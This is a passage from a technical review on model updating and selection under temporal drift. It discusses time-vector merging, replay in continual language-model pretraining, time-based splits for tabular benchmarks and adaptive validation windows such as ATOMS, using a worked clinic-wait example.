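Nylund and colleagues updated a 2012 summarisation model for a later year by adding the time vector of a language model trained on unlabelled text from that year and subtracting the corresponding vector for 2012. This improved the summaries, and the gain was larger for years further from 2012. But the method requires text from the target year, and they report results for whichever of many settings did best on that year. On many tasks, just rescaling the original model's vector also helped, so some of the gain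 may come from using later data to choose the scale. In their main experiments, Madaan and colleagues tested extrapolation without text from the target year and without using that year to choose settings.

*Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* (2026) also interpolates between time vectors, to adapt document search to different dates. It argues that training on similar text from neighbouring years produces nearby parameters, which are therefore safe to average. This supports interpolating between periods but does not show how to extrapolate beyond the newest one.

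*How to Merge Your Multimodal Models Over Time?* tests merging on a sequence of 20 image-and-text tasks. The standard method is to train every expert from the same original model, then combine them all. This did worse than training one model on each task in turn while mixing in examples from earlier tasks. The starting point for each new expert and the choice of models to combine for use mattered more than the merging formula. Sophisticated formulas gave at best small gains over a weighted average. The tests measured how well the models learned the tasks and kept their earlier abilities, so the results are only indirect evidence about performance on later data.

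### How much old text helps

A chain of models can also use old data directly by mixing it into each update, a practice called replay. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested replay in *TiC-LM* on 114 monthly web crawls from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 440 billion tokens, using 110 billion from the first month and about 2.9 billion in each later update.

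The next table compares updates that use no old data, half old data, or equal amounts of data from every month so far. In the last case, less than 1% of the data in the final update comes from the newest month. Each figure is the average log perplexity on later months, minus that of a reference model trained on all 114 months. Lower is better, and a difference of 0.01 corresponds to about 1% in perplexity.

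| Later text | No old data | Half old data | All months equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 0.145 | 0.151 | 0.164 |
| News pages | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.105 |
| Wikipedia, changed facts | 0.072 | 0.073 | 0.078 |
| Wikipedia, unchanged facts | 0.056 | 0.055 | 0.057 |
| Stack Overflow (programming questions) | 0.142 | 0.158 | 0.176 |
| PyTorch documentation | 0.175 | 0.189 | 0.238 |
| NumPy documentation | 0.065 | 0.044 | 0.041 |
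| Mathematics questions | 0.013 | −0.011 | −0.022 |

Training equally on data from all months raised perplexity by about 6.5% on later documentation for PyTorch, a machine-learning library first released in 2016. It lowered perplexity by about 2.4% for NumPy, a much older numerical library, and by 3.4% for mathematics. It made little difference on Wikipedia. The best mix of older and newer training data for a general model therefore depends on what people will use it for.

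The size of each update was fixed, so more old text also meant less new text. Old text can help for reasons other than lower variance. Replaying it restores subjects that later crawls cover less well. Li and colleagues found that crawls from before 2016 were the most valuable for mathematics, and that NumPy was most prominent in early crawls.

Replay helps much more on data from earlier months. On general web pages from those months, the same measure fell from 0.082 without old data to 0.007 with half old data. Replay is therefore the better choice for a model judged on all months together, although a model judged only on later web pages would do slightly better without it.

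### Recent results on web text

In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) trained separate models with 411 million parameters on single years of text from three large web collections. They tested each model on every year and compared its loss with that of the model trained on the test year. The difference grew smoothly with the number of years between the training year and the test year, and it was larger for predicting later text than earlier text.

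Some of this drift comes from how the text was collected. Common Crawl, the source of all three collections, widened its coverage in 2017, and the number of websites in the data doubled or tripled. A forecast based on earlier changes in the web itself could not have predicted this increase.

New crawls also contain a lot of old material. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, continued training six open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on crawls made after their original training data ended. Only about 30% to 40% of the web addresses in these crawls were new, so each update included a kind of replay with no need to store old data.

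After the updates, five of the six models got better at answering questions about events after their original cutoff, and five improved on earlier events. F1 rose by an average of 0.043 on the later events and 0.027 on the earlier ones. Öncel and colleagues also wrote questions from pages published after the last crawl in the new training data. Five models improved on these, and the average gain across all six was 0.028.

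An updated model can be more accurate on average and still get some questions wrong that the older model got right. On true-or-false questions about events before its cutoff, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 corrected 26.0% of its answers after the update, but got another 9.3% wrong that it had previously answered correctly.

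## Choosing a model without data from the future

The best training window, weights and model complexity depend on how the data will change after training. But the validation data used to compare candidate models, which are examples kept out of training, can only come from the past. Which model is chosen can depend on which part of the past the examples come from.

Suppose waits at the clinic rise by 2 minutes per period, and the clinic has to decide how many of its five estimates to average. In each period, the clerk times ten extra visits for validation. The table shows the expected squared error of each average under three kinds of validation and in period 6. It leaves out the noise in the test visits, which is the same for every option within a table row.

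| Test data | Newest only | Last two | Last three | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra visits from all five periods | 28 | 19 | 13.33 | 8.8 |
| Extra visits from period 5 | 4 | 3 | 5.33 | 16.8 |
| Period 5, after training up to period 4 | 8 | 11 | 17.33 | 26 |
| Period 6, the real target | 8 | 11 | 17.33 | 36.8 |

Validating on a random tenth of every past period favours the mean of all five estimates, whatever the speed of drift, because that mean lies in the middle of the periods. The validation error of this mean is 8.8, but its error in period 6 is 36.8. Validating only on visits from period 5 favours the last two estimates, because leaving no time gap between training and validation makes old data look less harmful than they are. The third method leaves the same gap as the real forecast and ranks the options correctly, but the models it compares cannot train on period 5.

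### Industrial data split by date

Random splits are common in research on tabular data, such as sales logs and bank records. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) examined 100 datasets used to compare methods for such data. Of the 53 sound datasets that may contain drift, only 15 came with the dates needed to split them by time. One task is to predict demand for shared bicycles from the time and the weather. After a random split, a model can estimate demand on a test afternoon from training examples from the same afternoon.

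TabReD is a benchmark of eight industrial datasets with dates. The tasks are to predict house prices, insurance purchases, the use of discount offers, loan defaults, restaurant cooking times, grocery delivery times, car travel times and temperatures. In every dataset, the test data come from a later period than the training data.

Rubachev and colleagues compared four methods on three time-based splits and three random splits of the same sizes, with 15 random seeds each. One of the methods, XGBoost, builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Its lead over the neural networks shrank on six of the eight datasets when the test data came from a later period. Boosted trees may be better at exploiting training examples from nearby dates, an advantage that disappears in real use. The ranking of the methods also changed, and scores generally varied more between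 seeds on the time-based splits.

In the full comparison on time-based splits, XGBoost still had the best average rank of any single model, 2.9, followed by two other kinds of boosted trees at 3.1 and 3.4. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) that first converts each number into a learned vector (an embedding) came next at 3.8. An ensemble of these MLPs ranked best overall at 2.4, as one would expect if averaging also reduces variance on later data.

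TabR and ModernNCA, more elaborate networks that predict by looking up similar training examples, had done well on earlier benchmarks but ranked 6.0 and 5.6 here, behind even a plain MLP at 5.0. Two methods meant to handle distribution shift, CORAL and retraining the network's last layer on the newest 20% of the training data, did not improve on the plain MLP either.

### Recent data for training or for validation

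TabReD reserves the newest data before the test period for validation, so models train only on older data. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, questioned this choice. They kept TabReD's test sets but split the earlier data into training and validation sets at random. Accuracy on the test sets improved, even though random validation ignores drift.

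The reason could be newer training data or different validation data. To separate the two, Cai and Ye changed one at a time. They tested an MLP with embeddings, ModernNCA, and TabM (an ensemble of MLPs), and measured the percentage rise in AUROC for classification and the percentage fall in error for regression.

| Change | Kept the same | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Train on data closer to the test period | Validation and test data | +1.62% |
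| Validate on data further from the training data, to resemble the gap before the test | Training and test data | +0.59% |
| Validate on data from before the training period instead of after it | Training and test data | −0.91% |

Newer training data helped ModernNCA most, by 2.19%, probably because that model uses training examples directly to make predictions. Better-placed validation data helped TabM most, by 0.83%.

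Validating on older data hurt results, but by less than training on newer data improved them. Cai and Ye therefore recommend training up to the last available date and validating on the oldest data, with about the same time gap between validation and training data as between training and test data. Across 11 methods, this improved results by an average of 2.18% compared with TabReD's split, almost the same as the 2.17% from a random split. The standard deviation between runs rose by 17%, compared with 154% for random splits. The 154% also includes differences between three ways of dividing the data, which anyone using a random split would face too.

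The ranking changed again with the recommended split. ModernNCA had an average rank of 4.9 and the MLP with embeddings 5.8, the reverse of their order in TabReD. The choice of validation data can therefore change which method looks best even when the test data stay the same.

These averages combine very different results across datasets. The gain from newer training data was 9.8% for house prices and 3.0% for discount offers, but averaged only 0.03% for the other six. One method, the plain MLP, also inflates the overall gain of 2.18%. Its AUROC for loan defaults rose from 0.47 to 0.55, which counts as a large improvement even though both scores are close to random guessing.

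Validating on past data assumes that drift over a given length of time is about the same in both directions. Cai and Ye found that the approach worked worst for house prices and discount offers, where the number of examples per day is most uneven. For discount offers, moving the validation data to the past lowered the performance of all three methods by more than newer training data had raised it.

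Even with steady drift, the clinic cannot use the oldest data to choose how strongly to favour recent data. If it used period 1 for validation, the estimate from period 2 would have an error of 8 and the newest estimate an error of 68. In period 6, these errors are swapped. Old validation data may still help to decide when to stop training or how flexible a model should be, which is how Cai and Ye used them.

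### How far back to look

Choosing how many recent periods to use for validation involves the same trade-off as choosing a training window, and Han and colleagues adapt this validation window to the data in a similar way. To compare models A and B, their method does the following:

1. Subtract B's loss from A's loss on each validation example.
2. For every window length $k$, calculate the average difference $\hat\Delta_k$ over the last $k$ periods and an allowance $\hat\psi_k$ for sampling noise.
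3. Compare each window with all shorter ones. Any disagreement beyond their combined noise allowances counts as a sign of drift:
$$\hat\phi_k = \max_{i\le k}\Big(\big|\hat\Delta_k-\hat\Delta_i\big| - \hat\psi_k - \hat\psi_i\Big)_+ ,$$
where the plus sign means that negative values become zero.
4. Use the window with the smallest $\hat\phi_k+\hat\psi_k$, and choose B if its average difference is positive.

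In the following hypothetical case, the method would use four months.

| Window | Average difference | Noise allowance | Sign of drift | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 4 months | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 16 months | −0.15 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Model B has done better recently, so the method chooses it. Using a fixed 16-month window would have led to choosing model A, which did better in the more distant past.

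Comparing the models on the same examples also reduces noise, because some examples are hard for both. If each model's losses have a variance of 1 and the correlation between the two models' losses is 0.9, the difference has a variance of 0.2. With separate examples for each model, the variance would be 2, so the comparison would need ten times as many examples per model to be equally precise.

To choose among more than two models, Han and colleagues use a knockout tournament, in which they pair up the models, keep the winner of each pair, and repeat until one is left. They prove that the chosen model's error is close to the best candidate's error plus a term for drift and noise, and that this term is nearly as small as it would be with the best validation window.

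They tested the method on two real datasets. The first task was to estimate the weekly share of machine-learning preprints about deep learning, from 15 training and 5 validation papers per week. The candidates were averages over 1 to 256 weeks. The second task was to predict apartment prices in Dubai from 211,432 sales over 16 years. The candidates were two kinds of tree-based models, each trained on five window lengths. The table shows the average error of the models selected with the adaptive validation window and with fixed ones. A period is a week in the first dataset and a month in the second.

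| Validation window | Preprint topics (error × 1,000) | Apartment prices |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 1 period | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| 4 periods | 4.5 | 0.069 |
| 16 periods | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 64 periods | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| 256 periods | 1.9 | 0.095 |

The adaptive window came close to the best fixed window for apartment prices, but its error for preprint topics was about 40% higher than that of the best fixed window. It avoided the worst results on both datasets, which matters when nobody knows the best window in advance. However, a fixed window of 16 periods did equally well on both.

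The tests were also easier than a real forecast because the test examples came from the same week or month as the newest training and validation examples. The method only had to find a good model for the present. Han and colleagues also left out the part of the noise allowance that covers rare, very large losses, although their proof requires it.

### A tournament of models and training windows

*The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* extends this method to choosing a model class and a training window together. Capponi and colleagues call their procedure ATOMS, short for Adaptive Tournament Model Selection. Each month, they train random forests and three kinds of penalised linear regression with various settings. The training windows are 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 months, as far as the data reach, and the full history. Every combination becomes a candidate in the tournament:

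1. Pick one of the remaining candidates at random as the pivot.
2. Compare the pivot with each of the others, using an adaptive validation window for each pair.
3. Eliminate the pivot and every candidate that does not beat it. If none beats it, the pivot wins the tournament.
4. Otherwise, repeat with the candidates that are left.

The number of comparisons ATOMS makes grows, on average, in proportion to the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, comparing every pair would take 4,950 comparisons. A knockout needs 99, but the best model may lose narrowly in one round and the model that beat it may lose narrowly in the next. These small mistakes can add up, so the guarantee for ATOMS is tighter. It also covers changes in the inputs, which the earlier proof for the knockout assumes do not occur. Up to logarithmic factors, the chosen model's error is within a constant multiple of the lowest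 value of the three-term error bound across all combinations of model class and training window.

Capponi and colleagues tested ATOMS on the daily returns of 17 industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016, with 129 predictors. They measured out-of-sample $R^2$, the fractional reduction in squared error compared with always predicting zero. The fixed-window alternatives choose from the same candidates, with the same range of training windows, but validate on a fixed length of history.

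| Validation window | Full period | 1990 recession | 2001 recession | 2007–2009 recession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMS (adaptive) | 0.049 | 0.027 | 0.125 | 0.041 |
| 32 months | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.096 | −0.001 |
| 128 months | 0.041 | −0.031 | 0.123 | 0.035 |
| All history | 0.043 | −0.031 | 0.117 | 0.039 |

Over the full period, the $R^2$ of 0.049 is 14% higher than the best fixed window's 0.043, but the squared error is only about 0.6% lower. Because all the methods share the same candidates, the comparison shows the value of adapting the validation window, but not the gain from choosing the model class and training window together.

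Among the fixed windows, the shortest did best in the 1990 recession, the middle one in the 2001 recession and the longest in the financial crisis of 2007–2009. ATOMS beat all three in each recession, but its lead in the financial crisis was only 0.002. Capponi and colleagues point out that this recession lasted 20 months, long enough for the fixed windows to include data from the crisis itself. By then the full history also included two earlier recessions, which may have been a better guide than the calm years just before the crisis.

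The 1990 result is less reliable than it looks. The data began in September 1987, so the full history was only 33 to 37 months long during the five months tested. The 32-month window left out just one to five of those months, yet its $R^2$ was 0.040 higher. From July 1990 onwards, it left out the stock market crash of October 1987, and that omission may explain much of the difference.

In each month, ATOMS trains on 80% of the trading days and validates on the rest. A model trained on the newest month is therefore also validated on other days from that month, so the validation does not measure the drift from that month to the next. A stricter test would use the newest month to validate only models trained on earlier months.

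Capponi and colleagues also used the forecasts to trade the 17 portfolios. The average monthly Sharpe ratio was 0.33 with ATOMS and 0.30 with the best fixed window. With a simpler rule that bets the same amount on each industry, up or down, the ratios were 0.359 and 0.354. The first strategy trades about 143 times the portfolio's value per year, but the calculation deducts only about 0.02% of the portfolio's value for trading costs. If trading cost 0.04% of the amount traded, the deduction would be 5.7% a year, so returns after realistic costs could be much lower.

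### Settings that would have worked one step earlier

Using later data to choose a setting makes a method look better than it is. At the clinic, the fitted line beats the newest estimate if waits keep rising by 2 minutes per period, but not if they level off. Someone who uses data from period 6 to decide whether to extrapolate can pick the better option in both cases, which nobody could have done in period 5.

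Chance also inflates the measured accuracy of the best setting. Suppose 20 settings are equally good, and their measured accuracies vary independently by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The best of the 20 will appear about 0.9 points better than the average. Madaan and colleagues criticise earlier work, including the time-vector study by Nylund and colleagues, for using later data.

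Their alternative is to choose the setting that would have worked one step earlier:

1. In period $t$, set aside the newest model and keep those from earlier periods.
2. For each possible setting, such as the size of an extrapolation step, use the earlier models to produce a forecast model for period $t$.
3. Test these forecast models on held-out data from period $t$, and find the best setting.
4. Apply that setting to the sequence that includes the newest model, and use the result on later data.

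The choice uses no later data and includes a real step forward in time. The newest model can still train on most of the data from period $t$, so there is much less conflict between using recent data for training and for validation.

However, one step is a small sample. At the clinic, where waits rise by 2 minutes per period, the newest estimate should be more accurate than the mean of the last two. But if the errors are normally distributed, it will do better in a single comparison in period 5 only about 64% of the time. Scoring the settings over several earlier steps would reduce this noise, and an adaptive validation window could be used to choose how many steps to include.

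The rule also works poorly if the best setting changes from one period to the next. In the news summarisation test by Madaan and colleagues, the best extrapolation step fluctuated over time, so last month's best step may be a poor choice for the coming month. This may partly explain why extrapolation did badly in their main tests. If the options included a step of zero, which leaves the newest model unchanged, the rule must often have chosen nonzero steps that did worse on later data.

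Another difficulty is that the model may have to last much longer than the one period tested. If waits at the clinic rise by 1 minute per period, the mean of the last two estimates does better in a test one period ahead, but the newest estimate does better three periods ahead. The clinic could test three periods ahead instead, but the models in that test could only use data up to period 2.

Testing on more past periods cannot reveal a change that has not happened yet. If waits rise by 2 minutes per period, a line fitted to the first four estimates has an expected error of 6 in period 5, compared with 8 for the estimate from period 4. So the rule favours the line on average, even if the trend is about to stop and the newest estimate would do better.
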